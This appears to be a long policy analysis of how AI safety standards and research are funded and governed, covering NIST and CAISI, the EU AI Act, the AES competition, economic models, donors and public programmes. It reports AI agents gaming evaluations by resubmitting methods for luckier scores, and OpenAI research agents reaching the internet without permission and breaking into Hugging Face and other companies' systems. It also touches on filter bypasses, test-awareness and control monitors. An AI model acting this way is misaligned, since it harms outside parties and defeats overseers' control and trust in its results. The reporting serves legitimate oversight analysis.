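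CAISI's AI Agent Standards Initiative aims to make agents secure and able to work with one another (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The centre had already tested how easily attackers could hijack agents. It concluded that evaluators must keep improving their shared methods and anticipate undiscovered weaknesses, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*.

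In January 2026 NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents and received more than 80 substantive replies. The first lesson in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) is that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks instead of building a new regime. That would be quicker, and it suits problems that resemble ordinary computer security failures, such as stolen passwords. It's less clear that those frameworks can deal with an agent that pursues its task in a way its operator never wanted, even though nobody has attacked it.

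In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent undermines its operator's controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as watching for unexpected activity and confirming that the agent is contained before work resumes. Developers can follow these steps without knowing why the agent misbehaved.

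### No power to compel

CAISI can't make a developer hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier developers is legally required to listen to it. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. CAISI appears to have tested the model concerned only days earlier, but its findings seem to have had little influence.

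The White House has also interfered with the centre directly. In April it removed the new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. In May, on White House instructions, the centre took down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

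The same article reports that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISSI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order, though testing continued internally. The order, which President Trump signed on June 2, created a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and gave the director of the National Security Agency control over which models it covers. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* reports that developers take part voluntarily and that the order does not authorise compulsory licences. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

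By November CAISSI still had no permanent director and still wasn't publishing its assessments. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more attention and money.

There is good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed report on how a model helps with a weapon could help someone build one. But only the government can use secret results, not hospitals, insurers, courts or researchers who want to check the method. The halt seems to apply to results for particular models, because the agent practices and the uplift draft came out after June. The halt also seems inconsistent with the administration's budget request for fiscal 2027, which included money for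 published evaluations.

Demand for agreed tests is growing. Companies that signed the White House accord in September have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Without a common testing method, each auditor must invent its own or accept the developer's.

### Delayed standards in Europe

The European Union's AI Act gives standards a formal role. European standards bodies write "harmonised" standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, regulators presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirements. A company can use another method, but must then show that it meets those requirements.

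In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. Their first draft for the Act, on quality management, reached public consultation that October. The two bodies then agreed to let drafts skip the final vote if they did well enough in the consultation, and aimed to have the main standards available by the end of 2026.

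The delay had several causes. Work began while lawmakers were still changing the Act, which became law only in 2024. The committees depend on volunteers and decide by consensus, which takes time when members disagree about untested technology. They also couldn't simply copy international standards, which mostly help an organisation manage risks to itself, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A committee may know how to specify the strength of a ladder but have no agreed way to decide how much discrimination is acceptable in software that sorts job applicants.

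The missing standards were a main reason the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A law that relies on standards can stall if they are late. For general-purpose models, the Act lets developers rely on a code of practice until harmonised standards exist, and independent experts finished that code in July 2025. The code was quicker to produce than the standards, but it gives developers more choice over which tests to use.

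### The encryption competition

NIST's most successful standard for a security technology came from an open competition to replace the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES was the government's main encryption method, but by the 1990s it had become too weak. It scrambled data with a secret key of 56 binary digits, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

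NIST announced in January 1997 that it wanted a replacement for the Data Encryption Standard and asked the public what to require. Its formal call that September specified the block size and three key lengths, the shortest of which was 128 bits, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. Entrants had to publish their designs and agree to let anyone use the winner without paying royalties. NIST would judge security first, then speed, memory use and how well each design worked on different machines.

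Fifteen candidates entered the first round in August 1998. NIST invited anyone to attack them, and the entrants had a reason to attack their rivals' designs. At the first conference, cryptographers, some of whom had designed rival entries, found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's candidate, MAGENTA, during the discussion after its presentation. A year later NIST picked five finalists, including designs from IBM and the security company RSA.

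Nobody found a practical attack on any finalist, so the choice depended on security margins and performance. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published its reasons. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001. Federal agencies had to use approved encryption for sensitive data, and NIST-approved laboratories checked products against known correct answers. Companies that wanted government customers adopted AES, and it soon spread to wireless networks and web browsers.

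The government paid for the staff, conferences and testing but gave the entrants no prize. Universities and companies paid for most of the design work and the attacks, and their main reward was reputation. In this case a small amount of public money attracted private effort, although entering cost little compared with almost any work on a frontier model.

In 2018 NIST published *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996–2017*, by David Leech, Stacey Ferris and John Scott. They asked organisations how much the standard had saved them compared with a world without it, then extrapolated the answers to the whole economy. They estimated a total benefit of at least $250bn over about 20 years. The estimated benefits were 29 times the costs for the survey's respondents alone and 1,976 times the costs for the whole economy.

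The gap between these ratios shows how much the estimate depends on the scaling. Respondents also had to imagine what would have happened without NIST, when another good cipher might well have become the common choice. The lower ratio is easier to defend, and even if it were five times too high, the programme would have been worth the money.

### What carries over to AI safety

A government could copy the competition's procedure by asking the public to comment on the requirements, rewarding rivals for finding faults, publishing its reasons and then using its own purchasing to create demand for the winner. This would probably work best for a narrow problem, such as stopping agents from obeying instructions hidden in emails. Judges could agree in advance that an agent fails if it carries out the attacker's instruction.

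A cipher fails if someone can recover the key, or tell its output from random data, with much less work than trying every key. Experts may argue about whether an attack is practical, but they can check the mathematics. Most of AI safety has no such definition of failure. Experts have no comparable way to decide whether an AI system has deceived its user, or how much help with biology is too much. The answer may depend on who is asking and what they already know.

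A single attack could also eliminate a cipher from a competition. AISI reported in late 2025 that it had found ways round the safeguards of every AI system it had tested, so the same rule would eliminate all of them. Judges would instead have to compare how often and how easily each one fails, which raises the same statistical problems that NIST's guidance is meant to solve.

AI models differ from ciphers as objects of study too. AES has a design that fits in a few pages and hasn't changed since 2001, so every failed attack has added to confidence in it. AI developers replace their models within months and keep the details secret. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which a cipher can't do. Publishing a successful attack on a candidate cipher harmed nobody, because nobody was relying on it yet, but publishing one on a model with millions of users could help criminals.

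### Immature methods

Developers may object that a standard would commit them to bad tests. In 2024 the software industry association SIIA complained that NIST had acknowledged gaps in measurement science in its draft guidance on misuse but hadn't adjusted its recommendations enough. Industry has an interest in postponing rules, but the complaint was reasonable, and tests still become outdated quickly. In December 2026, AISI revealed that an OpenAI model had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack in just over five hours. The test had taken five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A standard that used this test to identify dangerous models would have been out of date immediately.

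Standards bodies can reduce the problem by standardizing how tests are run rather than which questions they contain. A standard could require evaluators to say what they are measuring, use tasks the model hasn't seen, repeat the test and report the uncertainty. Evaluators could then replace the tasks every few months. NIST also asks for suggestions on how to limit its Zero Drafts to material "mature enough for standardization". The drawback of this caution is that the most serious risks are the last to get standards, because researchers understand them least.

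Once customers have built a standard into their products, replacing it is slow. NIST withdrew the encryption standard DES only in 2005, seven years after a public demonstration showed it was weak. NIST now faces a similar problem with older methods for exchanging keys and signing documents, which a powerful quantum computer could break. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, NIST promised in December 2026, after reviewing research by Anthropic, to publish a faster timetable for retiring these methods, but it gave no new dates. An AI standard would need an expiry date from the start and money for the people who revise it.

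### Who writes the standards

Large companies can afford to send engineers to years of standards meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the European AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies. These members know the technology, and a committee without them might write tests that nobody can run. But they have reason to choose tests that their employers' products already pass.

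The choice of test can settle a political question without appearing to. Civil rights groups argued in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that standards determine what evaluators measure and how. If a standard for a mortgage assistant covers accuracy and security but omits discrimination, a lender can truthfully advertise the assistant as certified even if it treats some applicants unfairly.

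Business groups like the present arrangement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) said NIST's leadership in bringing government and industry together to draft early standards is essential. Zero Drafts are meant to widen participation by letting anyone comment, but sitting on the committee that later rewrites the text takes far more influence and effort. Governments could also pay independent scientists and consumer groups to attend the committee's meetings. Two Belgians beat IBM in the encryption competition partly because the criteria were public and anyone could check the results. AI committees will find that harder to reproduce until they have tests whose results outsiders can verify.

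## The case for private funding

Developers can run tests that outsiders can't, because they hold the models, including unreleased ones. They have more computing power than any university and pay salaries that government laboratories struggle to match. Supporters of private funding therefore want developers and donors to lead safety research, with governments rewarding good work instead of directing it.

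Private funders can also move quickly. In 2026 the American grantmaker Coefficient Giving approved $10m to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It made the decision 12 days after the first conversation, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. By contrast, S. 3336, the Senate bill that would authorise the same sum for safety prizes, was still in committee in September.

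The commercial argument is that customers pay for reliability, so a developer can earn a return on its safety work without any law or grant.

### When a safer model earns a higher fee

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines this argument with an economic model in which one AI provider sells access to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost and the provider pays nothing directly.

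The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee for access. Each firm can add safety training of its own before it competes for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the number of training examples the firm adds, and n is the number the provider used. a is what the cost would be with a perfectly trained model, and b is the penalty for imperfect training. β measures how quickly accidents fall as training increases. ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's examples suit the firm's business. If ρ is 0.5, the firm benefits as much from 10 of its own examples as from 100 of the provider's, but the provider's examples benefit every firm.

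A model that causes fewer accidents is worth more to the firms that use it, so the provider can charge more for it. But the provider gets only part of the gain. Suppose extra training would save each of ten firms $1m and the provider can bargain for half of that. It would collect $5m in higher fees, so it wouldn't spend $7m on the training, although the firms would save $10m. The firms would do better by jointly paying for the training in advance, but they don't because each bargains separately, and only after the provider has decided whether to do the training.

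Firms can make up for a provider that does too little training by doing more themselves. In Tsoy's results, firms cut back their own training when the provider does more, but total training never falls. As long as the firms are adding to the provider's training, a provider that does too little mainly wastes money, because ten firms each do work that it could have done once for all of them.

Competition between the firms has mixed effects on safety training. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so firms generally do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. With ten firms, moderately similar products and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas give twice that level. However, competition also reduces each firm's sales, so each firm saves less by avoiding accidents. Under the same assumptions, going from two firms to ten lowers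 the level each firm aims for by a third. If there are enough firms, the provider makes up for this, because one round of training lets it charge all of them more.

Tsoy argues that competition between providers would lower fees without changing the amount of safety training. This offers limited reassurance because no provider in Tsoy's model can gain by releasing its product first. The model also covers only ordinary errors, such as abusive replies and bad advice, not catastrophic risks.

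### Audits, fines and subsidies

Tsoy also compares ways for a government to raise the amount of safety training, assuming that it can enforce its rules perfectly.

| Policy | Effect on safety training | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for the firms' products | Rises if the minimum is above the level firms would choose | Firms may stop using AI if the minimum is too strict |
| Audit of the provider's model against a minimum | The provider does more and firms may do less, but the total doesn't fall | The provider may leave the market if the minimum is too strict |
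| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits, which may slow the adoption of AI |
| Subsidy for safety training | Rises if the right party receives it | Needs public money |

A moderate audit can increase the industry's profits, because it makes the provider do training that the firms would have paid for together. A subsidy raises safety and profits, but its effect depends on who receives it. The money should go to the firms if they are adding their own training, since a small subsidy to the provider would mostly replace their work, and to the provider if the firms add nothing. The government could recover some of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

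In the earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak rule for the company adapting an AI model could make the product less safe. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model, which makes simpler assumptions about costs and leaves out competition and bargaining. Both results are theoretical, so a government can't yet be sure which model is closer to the real market.

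Liability may also improve safety less than its supporters hope. If a law moved existing liability from an AI provider's customers to the provider, the provider would raise its fees to match and safety wouldn't change. New liability would increase safety training if training could prevent most of the accidents. If it couldn't, the extra cost would reduce sales and profits, and companies might do less safety training.

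Tsoy's work therefore supports part of the case for private funding. Customers' losses give a provider a reason to make its model safer, even if the provider isn't liable for accidents. But government action can raise safety above the market level, and subsidies or moderate audits can do so without reducing the industry's profits.

### What developers' research has delivered

Developers' own research now includes experiments carried out by AI agents. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model to reduce ten known faults in smaller AI models. The faults included deception, inventing facts, seeking power, obeying instructions hidden in data and agreeing with users who are wrong.

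Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety tests. The score on each test was how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closed, so improving a model from 40% to 70% counted as closing half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined these scores using a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve the model's result on one of the tests scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

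For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further checks worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the faults in almost every comparison using Petri, an open-source tool that tests a model's behaviour in simulated conversations.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas and received 30, covering seven of the faults. The researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience, and they could spend up to eight hours developing each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

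Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between the agents and human researchers, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. The researchers may not have been the strongest in the field, since those at frontier developers could have more time, resources and incentive to find good ideas.

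Five AI agents working for 6.4 hours cost around $130 in model fees, at about $4 an hour each. A person paid the study's rate of $150 an hour would earn $1,200 for eight hours. The agents' figure leaves out the chips and the work of building the tests, but even if agents cost much more, a developer could use them to try many more methods than its staff could.

The approach depends on good tests. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. They warn that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluation. They also limit their claims to faults researchers can already measure, which excludes much of the work governments might want to fund.

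The main experiments used models that anyone can download, so a university with enough money for chips and model fees could have run them. In a further experiment, which needed Anthropic's own models, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. The best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after its full safety training. This experiment is better evidence for letting developers lead, because outsiders don't normally get to retrain an unfinished frontier model.

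### Donors and the industry fund

Donors can pay for research that has no customers. Coefficient Giving committed $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expects to commit more than $1bn in 2026, over ten times AISI's regular annual budget, though some of its grants cover several years. Its largest safety grant, $160m, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

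Coefficient Giving says that a shortage of staff, rather than money, is now the main limit on its work. Its budget depends heavily on Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200m from other donors that year across all its causes, including global health. If a few donors changed their minds, many safety researchers could lose their funding at once.

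The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to OpenAI, may become another large donor. It pledged $1bn in March 2026, after an earlier commitment of $25bn (Fortune, 2026). Much of the money will go to health research and to addressing AI's effects on jobs and children. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists AI model safety as one of four initial areas of its resilience work, alongside biological threats, cyber defence and young people. OpenAI says the model-safety money will support independent tests, industry standards and basic research. None of these announcements commits a fixed share of the $25bn to safety research.

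Developers also have a shared fund, but it is much smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the industry body Frontier Model Forum, set up its AI Safety Fund with several donors in October 2023. The fund totals more than $10m (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*), less than a tenth of one per cent of what Anthropic alone spent on operations in 2025. In December 2025 the fund announced over $5m for 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*).

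Those grants can still be useful. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes how the fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which helps developers judge whether a model could assist someone with dangerous laboratory work. All developers can use the same test, so it makes sense for them to share the cost. They could pay for much more research this way, but they have put very little into the fund, and its first administrator has closed. The Forum now runs the fund directly and will use the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems.

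### Tax credits and purchasing preferences

Governments could encourage private spending without choosing the projects. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes a tax credit for safety research, modelled partly on the American Orphan Drug Act of 1983. That law gave drug companies a credit for work on rare diseases, and hundreds of new drugs were approved in the following decades. Arbel argues that the companies already had plenty of money and the credit changed which diseases they spent it on.

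Suppose a developer could invent a safety method for $20m but expects to gain only $16m from it. A 25% tax credit would reduce the developer's cost to $15m and make the project worthwhile. Taxpayers would pay $5m, compared with $20m for a grant that covered the whole cost. But if the developer already spent $400m a year on qualifying research, it could also claim $100m for work it was going to do anyway. A credit that applied only to increases in spending would waste less. The government would also have to decide whether to pay the credit in cash to developers that owe no tax.

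The relabelling problem described earlier also applies to subsidies, because a developer could leave its research unchanged and describe more of it as safety work. Arbel thinks it would be irrational for developers to divert modest subsidies into capability research, which they already have every reason to fund, but this overlooks relabelling, which is an easier way to cheat. The audits that Arbel also proposes would therefore be essential.

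Another of Arbel's proposals would give the credit to customers. A business might get 10% off its bill for using a certified model. Foreign developers would then have a reason to seek certification too, as foreign manufacturers did when the United States offered tax benefits for energy-efficient products. The government could also favour safer developers in its purchasing and offer them faster security clearances or access to data for safety research.

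These measures depend on agreed tests. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and revise them once or twice a year. That could work for resistance to known attacks, but not yet for deception. Purchasing preferences also give a developer a reason to keep a good safety method to itself. Arbel suggests addressing this with patents that would let competitors use the method if they paid the inventor a modest fee.

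Arbel hopes that such rewards would make developers compete on safety, and cites Volvo, which let its competitors use its three-point seat belt in 1959 and became known for safe cars. But Ford had promoted seat belts in 1956 and gained no advantage over Chevrolet. Customers don't always reward safety, even when they can see it and it protects them.

### The breach at Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face is a harder test of the case for private funding, because the harm was to outsiders and came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had not released. No customer was paying for the research model, so making it safer could not have earned OpenAI the higher fees in Tsoy's model.

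OpenAI had several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In late June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity linked to the board, but the staff on duty let the test continue. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face and gained access to other companies' systems and some of OpenAI's own. OpenAI later admitted that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

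The company's training may have made the problem worse. In some runs, agents received rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment, which can teach them to do it again. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the agents did not behave as intended) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Exploiting a badly designed reward was one of the ten faults in Anthropic's study, but Chen and colleagues used short training runs and fixed tests. They warn that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, which makes research on them slower and more expensive.

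The breach weakens the claim that developers will act quickly because they are closest to the problem. OpenAI had the information in May and June and didn't stop the agents. Nothing in Axios's account suggests that staff kept the test running for commercial reasons, and a government laboratory could have made the same mistake. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

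OpenAI can reply that it disclosed the breach and brought in outside reviewers without waiting for a new law. In an update to its first public notice of the breach, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70m over two years for Redwood, so donors also help pay for scrutiny of developers. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, which excluded the warnings in May and June.

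### Who decides when to stop

OpenAI also slowed its own work. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and expand its monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller ones continued. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

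By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the "Critical" threshold in its safety policy. This meant the model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the policy required stronger safeguards during development and before release.

Supporters of private leadership can fairly point out that no legislature acted as fast as OpenAI did when it paused work. A developer can stop a training run within hours of finding a problem, while a regulator may need weeks to learn of it. However, OpenAI paused only after its agents had attacked other companies, and it decided for itself which work to stop and when to resume. A developer under more financial pressure could have kept going.

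Anthropic had promised to limit that kind of discretion. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards for increasingly capable models, included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The company removed the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

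Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone may make the world less safe, because less careful developers will continue and lead development. It would also lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. That may well be true, but it makes a developer's promise to stop least reliable when competition is closest. It is also a better argument for a rule that binds all developers than for leaving the decision to each of them.

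## Can publicly funded researchers improve frontier models?

Publicly funded research improves a frontier model only if researchers can study an important fault and the developer then changes something because of what they found. Companies control both steps, since they decide who may see an unreleased model and are generally free to ignore an outsider's method. A research programme can therefore produce plenty of papers, tests and software without making a model or safeguard work better.

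Some projects need a company's cooperation much more than others. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, left Google DeepMind for the institute thinking that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take". He still thinks companies are the easiest place for work that needs reinforcement learning at full scale or complete access to a frontier model's internals. But he writes that people who work there easily come to see this kind of research as the important kind, and that their safety teams end up pursuing a fairly narrow set of strategies that may not be enough. Irving now runs an independent research organisation, so he has an interest in this view, though he has also worked at both a company and a public institute.

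### AISI's tests and the fixes that followed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has recruited more than 100 technical staff and has "priority access to top models", according to its publication *The Alignment Project*. How its staff can use that access depends on how far developers have progressed with their own defences. AISI can try to break the safeguards that developers already have to stop people from using models to make biological weapons. But when it began studying AI control, which aims to limit the damage from a model that acts against its operator's wishes, no developer had such defences in place, so AISI's researchers had to simulate them and then attack them.

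The clearest evidence that government testing leads to fixes concerns safeguards against misuse. In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had changed its products and retrained its filters as a result. OpenAI had given the testers safeguards still in development and versions of its models that didn't refuse requests. The same month, Anthropic said that British and American government testers had found a way to disguise harmful conversations to get past its filters, and that it had redesigned the safeguards in response instead of just blocking that one method.

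These outcomes are real, and government employees achieved them with access that a university group would not normally get. But both accounts come from the companies, which choose what to disclose. There appears to be no public list of the faults AISI has reported and how developers responded to each. The fixes also changed the defences around the models more than the models' own tendencies. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025. Its work has probably made attacks slower and more expensive, which is worth funding but does not solve the problem.

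AI control is a less certain example. Irving reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now use monitors that review what their AI agents have done. AISI had studied such defences before developers adopted them, but so had Redwood Research and the companies' own staff, so it isn't possible to say how much credit AISI deserves. Adopting a method also doesn't guarantee a good result, as OpenAI showed when it missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach.

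AISI can also influence developers through governments. In his first days there, Irving checked the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, the safety promises AI companies made at a summit in 2024. He says much of this work happens in private, which makes it hard for outsiders to assess.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is AISI's fund for outside researchers who study how to make AI systems act as people intend. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15m. When AISI announced the first grants in February 2026, the fund had £27m, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several private funders and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia also support it, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

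The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute judged them on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and then had expert reviewers and a board assess the full proposals. It chose 60 projects in eight countries, about one in 13 of the applications. Grants range from £50,000 to £1m, and if the projects share the whole £27m, the average is £450,000.

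The three projects that AISI describes in most detail don't seem to need a company's secrets. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system with one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how the rules and incentives around an AI system affect its behaviour. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. A developer could try the Stanford method on its own models, but would first want evidence that it works as well as the developer's current method at a much larger scale. Adopting LawZero's design would take more work, because the developer might have to build a different kind of system.

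OpenAI said its contribution would not influence the fund's existing selection process, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. But that process already lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, so OpenAI could still influence which projects win even if its statement is true. The fund's advisory board also includes a researcher from Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Company involvement could help researchers choose problems that developers will act on, but it also makes the fund less independent of the firms whose models it may criticise.

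It's too early to judge the results, since the first projects have been running for less than a year. Each grantee must eventually write an evaluation report, and AISI's project team will check whether the project achieved what it agreed to do. A team could pass that check by writing a good paper, even if no developer reads it. Nothing published so far appears to show that a developer has changed a model because of one of these grants.

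### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds risky research, runs a programme that pays for mathematical tools that can prove a computer program or control system meets a written specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59m. If the tools work, a company could rely on a program that an AI system wrote without having to trust the system, because a separate checker would verify the proof.

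Researchers can do much of this without access to unreleased models. However, a proof covers only the properties in its specification. An engineer may be able to specify when a power grid is stable, but nobody knows how to write a complete mathematical definition of honesty.

According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA originally wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that companies should release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. ARIA set aside £18m to adapt AI models for this purpose and invited applications by October 1, 2025, but it dropped the competition close to the deadline.

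David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, gives the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities ARIA wanted to pay for would soon arrive anyway. He was already more likely than not to reject every applicant when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping. He quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved. ARIA moved the £18m to the mathematical tools.

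ARIA was probably right to abandon the competition. The money would have funded a team to compete with much better-funded companies, and a public body that can stop so quickly avoids one of the usual criticisms of government research. But ARIA gave up the part of the programme that would have involved training AI models, and it has scaled back its hope of changing how companies release them. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely, and the programme now concentrates on making software and infrastructure more secure.

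ARIA's grants have produced some usable work. A team studying drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the chains. Some of the theory projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* had closed by September 2026, while others were still running. Dalrymple expects frontier developers to use the open-source tools because verified proofs make good training exercises for new models. That could well happen, but part of the gain would be in capability, and there is no published evidence yet that a frontier developer has used the tools this way.

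### The American programmes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) set up the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023 with money from the donor Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The two organisations planned to spend $20m, and the NSF announced the first $10.9m of grants that October. As with most NSF grants, university researchers proposed the projects and expert reviewers assessed them. The programme covered many kinds of system that learn from data, including robots and vehicles, so a project could succeed without its researchers studying a frontier model. There appears to be no published evaluation of whether the grants changed any frontier model.

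AI Forge has a more direct link to frontier developers. DARPA and the NSF developed it with CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, after the White House's AI Action Plan called for such a programme in July 2025. Eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence bodies attended a workshop in January 2026, which produced a list of 15 research challenges in interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA's *AI Forge* argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial return.

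AI Forge promises university teams access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power. Each university may submit one five-page proposal, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, and a council picks the teams that will present their ideas in person or online. Winners have 12 months to complete the work and then demonstrate the results. The first cycle capped budgets at $1.5m, excluding computing costs. Teams should release their results under licences that let anyone reuse them, which removes one obstacle to adoption.

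No AI Forge projects seem to have started. In late August 2026, GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. DARPA reported nearly 130 responses to its request for information but still listed no funded projects in late October. Funding one project for each of the 15 challenges at the maximum budget would total only $22.5m before computing costs, and DARPA expected to fund just "several" projects at a time. AI Forge shows that universities want to do this research and that companies will help choose the problems, but it doesn't yet show that companies use the results.

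### Access to models

The programmes offer different kinds of access, and each allows different research.

| Access | What researchers can do | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid use of a released model | Study its behaviour and attack its safeguards | Anyone, with credits for some grantees |
| A model that anyone can download | Examine its internals and retrain it | Anyone with enough chips |
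| An unreleased model, or one without safeguards | Find dangerous abilities and faults before release | Government testers and others whom the company invites |
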